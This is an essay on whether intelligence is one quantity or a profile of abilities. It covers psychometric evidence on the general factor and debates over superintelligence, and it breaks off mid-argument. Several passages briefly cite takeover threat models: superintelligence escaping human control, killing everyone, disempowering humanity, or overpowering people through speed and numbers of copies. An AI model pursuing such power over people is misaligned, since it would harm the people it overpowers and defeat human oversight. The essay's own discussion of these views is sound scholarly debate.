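# Human intelligence as a profile of abilities, and whether a much more capable AI would differ from us in kind

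## The two questions and the terms they need

Many AI researchers use "intelligence" to mean the capacity to achieve goals by using information. On this definition, a mind is more generally intelligent the wider the range of goals it can achieve and surroundings it can achieve them in. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) adopt a similar definition in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Writers on the future of AI usually also assume that mice, chimpanzees, people and machines can be ranked on a single line from less to more intelligent, and that AI is moving up the line and likely to pass us. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about that picture, and their disagreement involves two questions that are easy to confuse: whether intelligence is one quantity or a collection of abilities that no single number captures, and whether an AI far above the human range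 would differ from people only in degree or in kind.

Both questions have recently become practical. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same day that society must decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. How much smarter is a question of quantity, but OpenAI's stated reason for wanting limits was that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, which sounds more like a worry about a difference in kind.

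### A calculator, a bat, a child and an AI model

A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than a ten-year-old child. A bat finds a moth in the dark by its echo, which the calculator, the child and a current AI model cannot do unaided. The child ties shoelaces, makes a sandwich and notices when a friend is upset. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel list everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity among the things AI systems still struggle with. To rank the calculator, the bat, the child and the AI model from least to most intelligent, we would first have to decide how much each ability counts.

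Even if this shows that intelligence is many abilities, it does not follow that the four differ in kind in any sense that ought to worry us. The calculator is far faster than the child, but the child can reach the same product with paper and enough time. A person with a microphone and an accurate clock can also do the calculation behind the bat's sonar. Sound travels about 343 metres per second, so an echo that returns after 20 milliseconds comes from something about 3.4 metres away.

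Even if intelligence is a single quantity, minds that differ in it could still differ in kind. Temperature is a single quantity, yet water is solid one degree below freezing and liquid one degree above. Similarly, a mind with slightly more intelligence might be able to do things that no mind with less could do at all. We would need evidence to know whether any mind is like that, but the idea is coherent, so the two questions are separate.

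Some people deny that intelligence is a single quantity but accept that a much more capable AI could differ from us in kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, take this position in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page "Is 'intelligence' a simple scalar quantity?", they answer "No", but they also see a "clear and qualitative gap" between people and chimpanzees and think a gap of that sort could open between AI and people.

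### Profiles, single scales and superintelligence

An *ability profile* is a list of how well a mind does in each kind of task, with no overall score. The *single-scale view* is the view that one can rank minds, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. Hardly anyone who defends it thinks the ranking is exact or complete. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who reject this view, call it the linear model. In human testing, the line's statistical counterpart is the *general factor*, the single quantity that best summarises how test-takers differ across many mental tests.

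We can compare two lists of abilities without adding up the scores. Suppose there are only two abilities, mathematics and handling objects, each scored from 0 to 10. An AI scores 9 and 2, and a child scores 3 and 6. The AI leads by 11 to 9 if we add the scores, but with the same abilities the child leads by 15 to 13 if we count handling objects double. If the AI instead scores 7 for handling objects, it leads in both abilities, so it has the higher total however we weight them, as long as each counts for something. This is the simplest case of *across-the-board superiority*, which means being at least as good in every ability that matters and better in most. We judge it by comparing the lists entry by entry.

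The standard definitions of superintelligence have this form. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He wrote "all" because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, used the word for a mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". His definition allows a superintelligence to be worse than us at a few things, and it doesn't specify which domains are "of interest". Elsewhere in the book, in passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote alongside both definitions, Bostrom describes a machine rising from below a "human baseline"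 to parity and then far past it. That description places intelligence on a single scale, which his definition does not require.

Lawmakers have set a lower bar. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* as any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet the first test by equalling people in many fields while remaining worse than a child in others, and such a system would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

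### Three kinds of scale

People who say that an AI is, or soon will be, ten times smarter than we are assume a scale on which multiplication makes sense. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), sorts scales by what can legitimately be done with their numbers and is still the usual starting point.

An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. The words "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" form an ordinal scale of temperature, and we could number them 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 1, 2, 50 and 900 without gaining or losing information. An *interval scale* adds equal steps. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. A *ratio scale* has equal steps and a true zero. In kelvins, which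 start from absolute zero, the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, so the warmer is about 3.5 per cent hotter, and this ratio does not depend on an arbitrary zero.

Stevens classified scales by how freely one may change the numbers while the scale still serves its purpose. If one may make any change that keeps the numbers in order, the scale is ordinal. If one may only stretch and shift them, replacing each *x* by *ax* + *b*, it is an interval scale. If one may only stretch them, replacing each *x* by *ax*, it is a ratio scale.

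An IQ score is a rank converted to a number, and convention sets its zero and the size of its steps. In the classical procedure, testers add up each person's correct answers, rank the people in a large reference sample by their totals, and spread the ranks along a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. Someone who outscores about 84 per cent of the sample gets 115, and someone who outscores about 98 per cent gets 130. Scores of 140 and 70 don't show that one person is twice as intelligent as the other, because the ratio depends on the scale. With a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 767 and 300, a ratio of nearly 2.6. A 2026 essay on measuring AI, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, notes that if the mean were set at zero, the same calculation would make anyone above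 average infinitely smarter than the average person.

The equal spacing of IQ points is no better founded than the scale's zero. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the scores are fitted to a bell curve, which makes the equality, in the essay's phrase, "literally true by stipulation". A different curve fitted to the same ranks would give different steps. Stevens had reached much the same view in 1946, when he classed intelligence scales as ordinal and allowed only that they try to approximate interval scales. The order of the scores is still meaningful, since someone with an IQ of 130 did better on the tests than someone with 100, and probably would again.

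IQ is also hard to extend to machines because it ranks people against one another. If we ranked all eight billion people, the top person would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of roughly 195. A machine that outscored everyone would be above the end of this scale, but we could not tell from the ranking how far above, so giving it an IQ of 300 would be arbitrary.

AI developers face the same problem with their own measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for *perplexity* as a "shared benchmark for general intelligence". Perplexity measures how badly, on average, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. On the logarithmic scale that OpenAI tracks, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The scale has a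 true zero for prediction error, but as a measure of intelligence it doesn't even have equal steps. Pachocki concedes that no model can reach zero, that nobody knows the lowest achievable value, and that near that value a smaller gain in perplexity will correspond to a larger leap in intelligence.

Even the order of two models can depend on which number is used, so anyone who calls one of them more intelligent has to say by which number. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, says that GPT-4.5 predicts text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902, where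 lower is better), but that o3 leads by 149 to 137 on an index that combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks).

Some comparisons between minds use ratio scales. Time and the number of workers both have a true zero, so "twice as fast" and "a thousand times as many" are exact claims in a way that "twice as smart" is not. Chess ratings come close, since one can convert them into odds of winning, which have a zero. But the best chess programs now never lose to a person, so by this measure they would be infinitely better at chess than the world champion, and few chess players would describe the difference that way.

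### Three senses of "qualitative gap"

Suppose an AI does reach across-the-board superiority. If we call the gap between it and us qualitative, we mean that more time or more people would not close it. Writers mean at least three things by such claims, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

A *gap in practice* exists when people could do the task, but only with an unrealistic amount of time or number of workers. A search engine finds a phrase among a billion web pages in less than a second, while a person who read one page a minute, without sleeping, would need about 1,900 years. Because only the size of the job puts it beyond us, one may doubt that this gap should be called "qualitative". Still, it is the most common way in which machines already exceed us, and a person who needs the answer today cannot get it without a machine.

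A *gap in principle* exists when people could not do a task even with unlimited time, memory and paper. A cat left in a station with a train timetable will never plan a journey, and neither will a thousand cats. The claim about AI is that some tasks are beyond people in the same way. This is a much stronger claim than the one about the search engine, and it is hard to defend because a person with enough paper could in theory carry out by hand every step that a computer program takes.

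A *gap in understanding* exists when people could not grasp a result even if someone showed it to them and explained it. A dog benefits from its rabies vaccination, but no explanation could make it understand why the injection was worthwhile. A gap in practice can exist without a gap in understanding, since anybody can read a page once a search engine has found it. The reverse is also possible, because a person who worked through a program's billions of steps by hand might get the right answer without understanding why it is right. Similarly, mathematicians failed for some ninety years to find a Navier-Stokes proof, but whether they can follow the one they now have is a separate question.

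### Who holds what

In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander defends a moderate single-scale view, in which "smarter", like "stronger", is shorthand for many correlated abilities. On this view Einstein is clearly smarter than a toddler, but there is no clear answer as to whether he was smarter than Beethoven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that intelligence is a profile, as do the technology writer Kevin Kelly and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that minds qualitatively beyond ours could arise, as does Bostrom, who distinguishes minds that are merely faster or more numerous than ours from minds that think better. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, holds that human-like minds could overpower us by speed and number of copies alone, where copies are instances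 of one AI model running at the same time. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people could understand anything that can be understood at all.

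## The case for one scale: the general factor in human test scores

The best evidence for the single-scale view comes from human test scores. In nearly every set of mental tests that psychologists have tried, people who do better than average on one test tend to do better than average on the others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold* and summarise it with a quantity called the general factor, or *g*. If scores on different tests were unrelated, so that a large vocabulary went with poor arithmetic as often as with good arithmetic, it would make little sense to call one person more intelligent than another.

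### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He began by testing the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire, one at a time in his house, to find the smallest difference in pitch, brightness and weight that each could reliably detect. His measures of intelligence were a ranking of the children by cleverness in school and two rankings by common sense out of school, which he got by asking the two oldest children about the rest.

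He then went to a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow, where he could use examination results. The table gives the correlations he found among 22 boys who took music lessons, after he had adjusted their school rankings for age. A correlation is 0 when someone's standing on one measure doesn't help predict their standing on the other, and 1 when it predicts that standing exactly.

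| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Telling pitches apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Spearman thought the true relationships were stronger, because imprecise measurement lowers the observed correlation. To correct for this, he divided each observed correlation by the square root of the product of two others, the correlations between repeated measurements of each ability. He tested the method with target shooting. A man and a woman fired at the same series of numbered bands, and their hits correlated at 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, so the corrected correlation is 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1. This is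 the right result because they had aimed at the same bands.

When Spearman applied the correction to the village children, he again got a correlation of almost exactly 1 between what the rankings of intelligence had in common and what the sensory tests had in common. He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". That was a strong conclusion to draw from 24 children. The sensory tests correlated with each other at only 0.25 on average, and if that average had been 0.35, the corrected correlation would have been 0.87. The paper's lasting contributions are the pattern of positive correlations and the idea of summarising them with one number.

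### How one factor comes out of many tests

If a single quantity accounted for the correlations among the boys' six measures, the correlation between any two measures would be the product of their correlations with that quantity. The table fits this pattern rather well. A factor analysis gives classics a correlation of 0.96 with the common factor and French 0.88, which predicts a correlation of 0.84 between them, and Spearman observed 0.83. For pitch and music, the predicted correlation is 0.43 and the observed one is 0.40.

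To see how much of the variation between people one factor can capture, suppose we give many people three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. We scale the scores so that each test has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, for a total of 3. The *first principal component* is the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of this variance as possible. Because the correlations are all equal, the tests get equal weights, and the size of the component is the sum of any row of the correlation table, 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. So it captures 2 of the 3 units of variance, or 67 per cent. Two further components, of size 0.5 each, capture the rest.

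In general, *n* tests that all correlate at *r* have a first component of size 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. With ten tests and the same correlation of 0.5, it is 5.5, and its share of the variance drops to 55 per cent. Even with three uncorrelated tests the share is 33 per cent, because the three components are equal in size. A percentage therefore means little until we know how many tests went into it. It also depends on the method. A factor analysis that sets aside the variance specific to each test would give 50 per cent for either three or ten tests correlated at 0.5.

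*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60 per cent as the typical share of variance that the general factor explains in real test batteries, and the psychologist Ian Deary gives 40 to 50. Most of the early data came from Western countries, so Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham analysed 97 samples from elsewhere, with 52,340 people in all, in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019). Factor analysis produced a single factor in 71 samples. In 23 of the other 26, it produced several correlated factors, and a second round of analysis on those produced one. The first factor explained 45.9 per cent of the variance on average, about the same as in Western samples. *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal* (Fradera, 2018) pointed out that the general factors found in different datasets need not be the same factor,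 though that is the obvious explanation.

Even with a general factor this large, a person can be much better at some tests than others. A factor that accounts for 46 per cent of the variance correlates with a typical test at about 0.68. Someone whose general score is 130 would therefore be expected to get about 120 on any one test scored on the same scale, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. They would probably do better on it than an average person, but may well do worse than someone whose general score is 115.

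### Whether different tests find the same factor

Psychologists choose which tests go into a battery, so a different choice might produce a different general factor. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) tested this with 436 adults from a study of twins raised apart, which also included many of their spouses and other relatives. Each person took three batteries, 42 tests in total, built by different teams with different ideas of what makes up mental ability. The tests included mental arithmetic, spelling, rotating shapes, recalling pictures and thinking of new uses for an object. The general factors from the three batteries correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

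A second study, *Still just 1 g* (2008), repeated the exercise with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen, whose tests relied much more on perception and dexterity and much less on words. The correlations between the batteries' general factors were all at least 0.95, except those with one battery of four very similar reasoning puzzles, where the lowest was 0.77. A battery seems to need varied tests to produce the usual factor, but it doesn't seem to matter much which ones.

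These figures describe statistically estimated factors, with measurement error removed, and people's actual scores agree less closely. Jensen (1992), a leading defender of *g*, estimated *g* separately from the verbal and nonverbal parts of one widely used adult intelligence test. The two estimates correlated at 0.80, which impressed him because the two parts have no visible content in common. But at that correlation, if scores follow a bell curve, about three people in ten would get two IQs that differ by ten points or more. Odermatt, Schweizer and Grob likewise report that, in the research on general scores, the scores agree well for groups but only to a limited extent for individuals.

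### What the factor predicts

Scores on cognitive tests correlate with later school results, income, health and length of life, as de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2020) note. The link with school learning is especially strong. Kaufman and colleagues (2012) compared the general factor in ability tests with the one in school achievement tests, in two large samples of American children and teenagers, and found an average correlation of 0.83. The square of a correlation gives the proportion of variance that two measures share, so the two factors are close but not identical, sharing about 69 per cent of their variance.

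The figure for work is lower, and psychologists dispute it. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, which was the standard figure for two decades. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31. Much of the difference comes from how they corrected for the fact that employers can rate only the people they hired. If employers hired mostly high scorers, the narrow range of scores makes the correlation look weaker than it would be among all applicants. Schmidt and Hunter adjusted for this, but Sackett's group argued that the adjustment was far too large for most of the underlying studies, which had tested people already in the job. General ability accounts for about 26 per cent of the variation in job performance on the older figure and about 10 per cent on the newer one. Even 10 per cent is useful to an employer,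 but it is weak support for the idea that one number accounts for most of what makes people competent.

### Correlations without a common cause

People differ along something like a single scale, and the scale is roughly the same whichever tests we use. Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric g*, this statistical regularity, from *psychological g*, a single general ability of the brain that would explain it. Almost everyone accepts psychometric *g*, but the evidence for it doesn't establish psychological *g*.

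In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson, Spearman's most persistent critic, used throws of dice to produce artificial test scores. He argued that Spearman's results were equally consistent with the presence or absence of a general ability. His idea became known as the *sampling model*. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small elements, such as pieces of knowledge, inherited traits and habits of thought, and each person has a 50% chance of being strong in each one, independently of the others. Every test draws on a random half of the elements, and your score is the number of those 500 in which you are strong. Any two tests will share about 250 elements, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5.

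Three such tests reproduce the worked example exactly, with a first component that accounts for 67 per cent of the variance, although nothing in this imaginary mind is general. If one test uses a proportion *p* of the elements and another a proportion *q*, they correlate at √*p* × √*q*. This is again a product of two numbers, one for each test, which is the pattern that Spearman took as the mark of a single factor. The model also reproduces the agreement between batteries. If each test draws on a random half of the elements, the total scores of two separate ten-test batteries correlate at 0.91, and those of two fifty-test batteries at 0.98, because a large battery uses nearly every element.

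Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived the theory in a modern form in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). "Bonds" was Thomson's word for the elements. In 2013, Bartholomew and two colleagues showed in *Measuring mental capacity* that the bonds model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

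Defenders of *g* reply that data that can't rule out Thomson's theory can't rule out Spearman's either. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, argues that Thomson merely restated Spearman. He says an element that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so a person's total stock of elements is general intelligence divided into parts. He also asks how a mind would know which half of its elements to use on a given problem. Hans Eysenck (1987) cited experiments showing that reaction times on very simple tasks, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, correlate somewhat with intelligence test scores. This is hard to explain if tests correlate because they use many of the same elements.

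Tredoux is right that we can add up someone's elements, call the total their general ability, and use it to predict how they do on a new test. But a total differs from a cause when we try to raise someone's scores. If one general capacity sets all the scores, improving it would raise them all. In Thomson's imaginary mind, we could improve only one element at a time, and each improvement would raise the scores on about half of the tests by one point.

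Hardly anyone believes that the mind works like the thousand coin tosses in Thomson's model. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who used the model in a well-known attack on *g*, said he didn't mean it as a serious picture of thought. The LessWrong post *g a statistical myth* reasonably responds that the attack would be more convincing if someone had a credible theory of the mind that fitted the data without anything like *g*. Two later theories were attempts to provide one.

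### Abilities that help each other grow

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed *mutualism* in 2006. In their model, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others to develop. A child with a good vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and a child who reasons better can work out what new words mean. The growth of ability *i* follows the equation

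d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ is how fast it grows, and *K*ᵢ is the level it would reach on its own, given the person's genes and surroundings. The first term is growth that slows as the ability approaches *K*ᵢ. The second adds up the help from all the other abilities, where *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute.

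Suppose vocabulary and reasoning help each other with a strength of 0.25, so that each ends up at the limit it would reach alone plus 0.25 times the other's final level. Anna has a limit of 12 for both, and both end up at 16, since 12 + 0.25 × 16 = 16. Ben has the same limit for vocabulary but a limit of only 6 for reasoning, and he ends up at 14.4 for vocabulary and 9.6 for reasoning. His vocabulary is lower than Anna's because his weaker reasoning gave it less help. Across many children whose two limits are unrelated and equally variable, the final abilities would correlate at 0.47. A factor analysis would find a general factor, although nothing in any child's head would correspond to it.

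Unlike Thomson's theory, mutualism makes a prediction about how people change. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested it in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, with 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A model with these mutual effects fitted the data better than one in which a general factor drove both abilities. This is evidence for mutualism, but the study covered only two abilities and two occasions, and an unmeasured influence, such as good schooling, might have raised both abilities.

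Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in their 2016 *process overlap theory* that nearly all mental tests rely on a small set of processes for controlling attention and holding information in mind, as well as on processes specific to words, shapes or numbers. A strength in the specific processes can't make up for a weakness in the shared ones. Suppose solving a puzzle requires both keeping track of it and understanding its content. If your chance of keeping track is 0.6 and your chance of understanding is 0.9, whether the puzzle is about words or shapes, you solve it 54 per cent of the time. Perfect understanding of words would raise that to 60 per cent on word puzzles and leave shape puzzles unchanged, whereas raising your chance of keeping track to 0.9 would take you to 81 per cent on both.

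On this account, *g* results from people's test scores and does not cause them. A defender of *g* might say that attention control, if nearly every test depends on it, is an excellent candidate for general intelligence. Kovacs and Conway reply that it is several processes, and that different tests use different mixtures of them. This seems to me to be only a disagreement about what deserves the name, but their theory has a consequence that matters for very capable minds. When attention control is close to perfect, only specific abilities make a difference, so scores on different tests should correlate less strongly among the most able people. Spearman reported a pattern like this in 1927, and many later studies, though not all, have found it too.

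### Thurstone's abilities and the hierarchy

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, objected to *g* on different grounds. In 1938 he analysed a large battery of tests and found seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial thinking, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. He found no general factor, although Spearman had found one in the same kind of data. Both results were possible because the mathematics doesn't fix the factors uniquely. Similarly, we can describe the position of every town on a map by its distance north and east of some point, or turn the axes by 30 degrees and describe the same positions equally well. Thurstone turned his axes so that each test depended on as few factors as possible.

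This worked less well than Thurstone hoped, because the seven abilities turned out to be correlated. Once he allowed for that, a general factor emerged from the correlations. Most psychologists now accept a compromise, the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll model*, whose modern form comes from the American psychologist John Carroll's 1993 re-analysis of more than 460 datasets. The model has three levels, with *g* at the top. The middle level contains some eight to ten broad abilities, including *fluid reasoning* (solving unfamiliar problems) and *crystallised knowledge* (what a person has learned). The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory span.

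Despite the joint name, John Horn never accepted the top level. He expected different batteries to yield different general factors, but the three batteries in *Just one g* (Johnson and Bouchard, 2005) did not. Psychologists agree less about which separate abilities lie beneath the general factor. In a second paper that year, Johnson and Bouchard report that an older scheme, which divides abilities into verbal and perceptual ones, fitted the same 42 tests substantially better than the division into fluid and crystallised abilities. This disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to replace the single number with an agreed list of abilities, including Howard Gardner with his theory of separate intelligences.

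### Is *g* a thing?

Stephen Jay Gould, an American palaeontologist, made the most widely read case against *g* in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. He charged psychologists with *reification*, treating an abstraction as a physical thing. Factor analysis always gives us axes, he argued, and Spearman's choice of axes was no truer than Thurstone's, so looking for *g* in the brain or the genes was a mistake. He added that we would expect positive correlations whether ability were entirely inherited or came entirely from good homes and schools. Spearman had invited the charge of reification because he believed, as Science News' *Essence of g* recounts, that *g* tapped a kind of "mental energy".

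The usual reply is that a summary measure can be sound without corresponding to a physical thing. Economists calculate a consumer price index from a basket of goods, for example, and another reasonable basket would give much the same answer. The index helps to predict wage demands and interest rates, even though inflation is not a substance in the goods. The general factor is similarly stable from one test battery to another, which refutes Gould's claim that it is an arbitrary product of the method. Thurstone's axes don't eliminate it either, because it reappears when we let them correlate.

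But the stability of *g* can't show that Gould was wrong about psychologists who treat *g* as a cause, because *g* would also be stable in Thomson's imaginary mind. Similarly, prices sometimes rise together because of a single cause, such as an increase in the money supply, and sometimes for many unrelated reasons, and we can't tell which from a price index.

### A scale for ranking people

The general factor describes how people differ from one another, so it leaves out anything they all have in common. Adding 50 marks to everyone's score on every test would leave all the correlations the same. Nearly every adult can hold a conversation, recognise a friend's face and find the way home. A test of these abilities would show few differences between people and contribute almost nothing to *g*, yet they are among the abilities that most clearly distinguish a person from a calculator.

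Inferring what goes on in one mind from differences between people requires a separate argument. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* makes this criticism of theories that treat *g* as something at work inside each test-taker. Typing shows how a pattern across people can reverse within one person. People who type faster usually make fewer mistakes, because both come with practice, but if you make yourself type faster today, you will make more.

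Researchers have also looked for general factors outside our species. Krakauer cites evidence of one in mice, and others have given batteries of tests to apes. A strong general factor appears in the benchmark scores of AI models, though Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that it may largely reflect model size. A general factor among mice lets us rank mice against each other, but not place them on the human scale or determine whether any scale includes both species. Pocket calculators would probably have a general factor too, since one that adds quickly is likely to multiply quickly, but ranking them by it wouldn't help us compare the best calculator with a ten-year-old.

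## The case for a profile of separate abilities

People who think of intelligence as a profile of abilities can accept the evidence for a general factor in humans, because most of them are mainly interested in comparing different kinds of minds. But the best-known theory of separate abilities is about humans, and the evidence is mostly against it.

### Separate intelligences in people

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have seven intelligences: linguistic, musical, logical-mathematical, spatial, bodily-kinaesthetic (the skill of a dancer or a surgeon), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising plants, animals and other things in nature. His evidence came less from test scores than from prodigies, the way each ability develops in childhood, and cases of brain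 damage that destroyed one ability and spared the rest. The Russian composer Vissarion Shebalin, for example, lost much of his speech to a stroke but continued to compose.

Cases like Shebalin's show that different parts of the brain do different jobs, which hardly anyone denies. They don't show that the abilities are unrelated across people. Breaking a leg doesn't weaken the arms, yet people with strong legs tend to have strong arms too.

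If Gardner's intelligences were separate, we could predict little about someone's standing in one from their standing in another. In 2006 Beth Visser and two colleagues gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests mostly correlated substantially with a general factor, while the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests correlated more weakly. So the theory does best for abilities that depend most on the senses, the muscles or personality. Even music was not very separate among Spearman's schoolboys, since the more musical boys tended to do better in every school subject. Gardner objects that short written tests favour linguistic and logical ability whatever they are supposed to measure. He may be right, but he has not offered a set of tests on which scores for the different intelligences are largely independent.

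Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Gardner for the claim that intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. This is the weakest step in their case against the single-scale view, but they hardly need it, because most of their argument concerns minds of different kinds and would hold even if these skills correlated perfectly in people.

### Adding up the abilities

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, called "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept" because intelligence has many dimensions. If it had only one, he argued, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a squirrel, a gorilla and a parrot, and nobody can. A squirrel remembers for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other abilities are weaker than ours. Kelly blames our urge to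 rank animals on an old picture of evolution as a ladder with people at the top. He points out that every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so bacteria are as highly evolved as we are.

Kelly's point about evolution supports his argument less than he suggests, because species that have been evolving for equally long can still differ in ability. Cheetahs, for example, are faster than tortoises. His animal examples are better evidence because, as with the calculator, the bat and the child, any ranking depends on how much weight we give each ability.

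Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop this into three complaints about using "human-level" intelligence as a mark on a scale. They say the standard shifts, is unprincipled, and is vague.

The standard for intelligence shifts because people tend to drop a test once a machine passes it. People considered chess a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it. John McCarthy, who gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, reputedly joked that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". More recently, The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Changing a standard is sometimes justified. Dropping chess as a test was right because people had assumed that nobody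 could play superb chess without being clever in general, and chess computers refuted them. This is also good evidence that intelligence is a profile of separate abilities.

In their view, the standard is unprincipled because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, yet nobody proposes using them as the benchmark. People are poor at abstract logic, hold very little in mind at once, and would fail at nearly all their goals in the deep sea or the sky. This is a fair complaint about measures of intelligence as such, but it matters less if we want to know whether an AI could do our jobs or take power from us, since human tasks are then the relevant ones.

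The strongest objection to the single-scale view is that it is vague. To give a mind one score, we would have to divide all thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts, measure performance on each, and choose a formula to combine the results. If one model built this way gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different number.

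Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the case of researchers who reply that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries". People have general intelligence and a pocket calculator lacks it, just as some men are clearly bald although no exact number of hairs makes a man bald. This is right about calculators, which do one thing, but it doesn't help with the machines in dispute, which are far better than people at many things and far worse at many others.

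### Whether people are general

If people are the standard for general intelligence, it matters whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks it is not. In December 2025 he dismissed the concept of general intelligence on a podcast, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. He said we only think of ourselves as general because we cannot see what we are missing. For example, he said "we suck" at chess because we can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

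LeCun's most striking argument is based on counting possible tasks. He had given it in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose that each fibre is either on or off, and that a task requires the brain to answer yes or no to every pattern, for instance yes if the pattern contains a face. How many different tasks of this kind are there?

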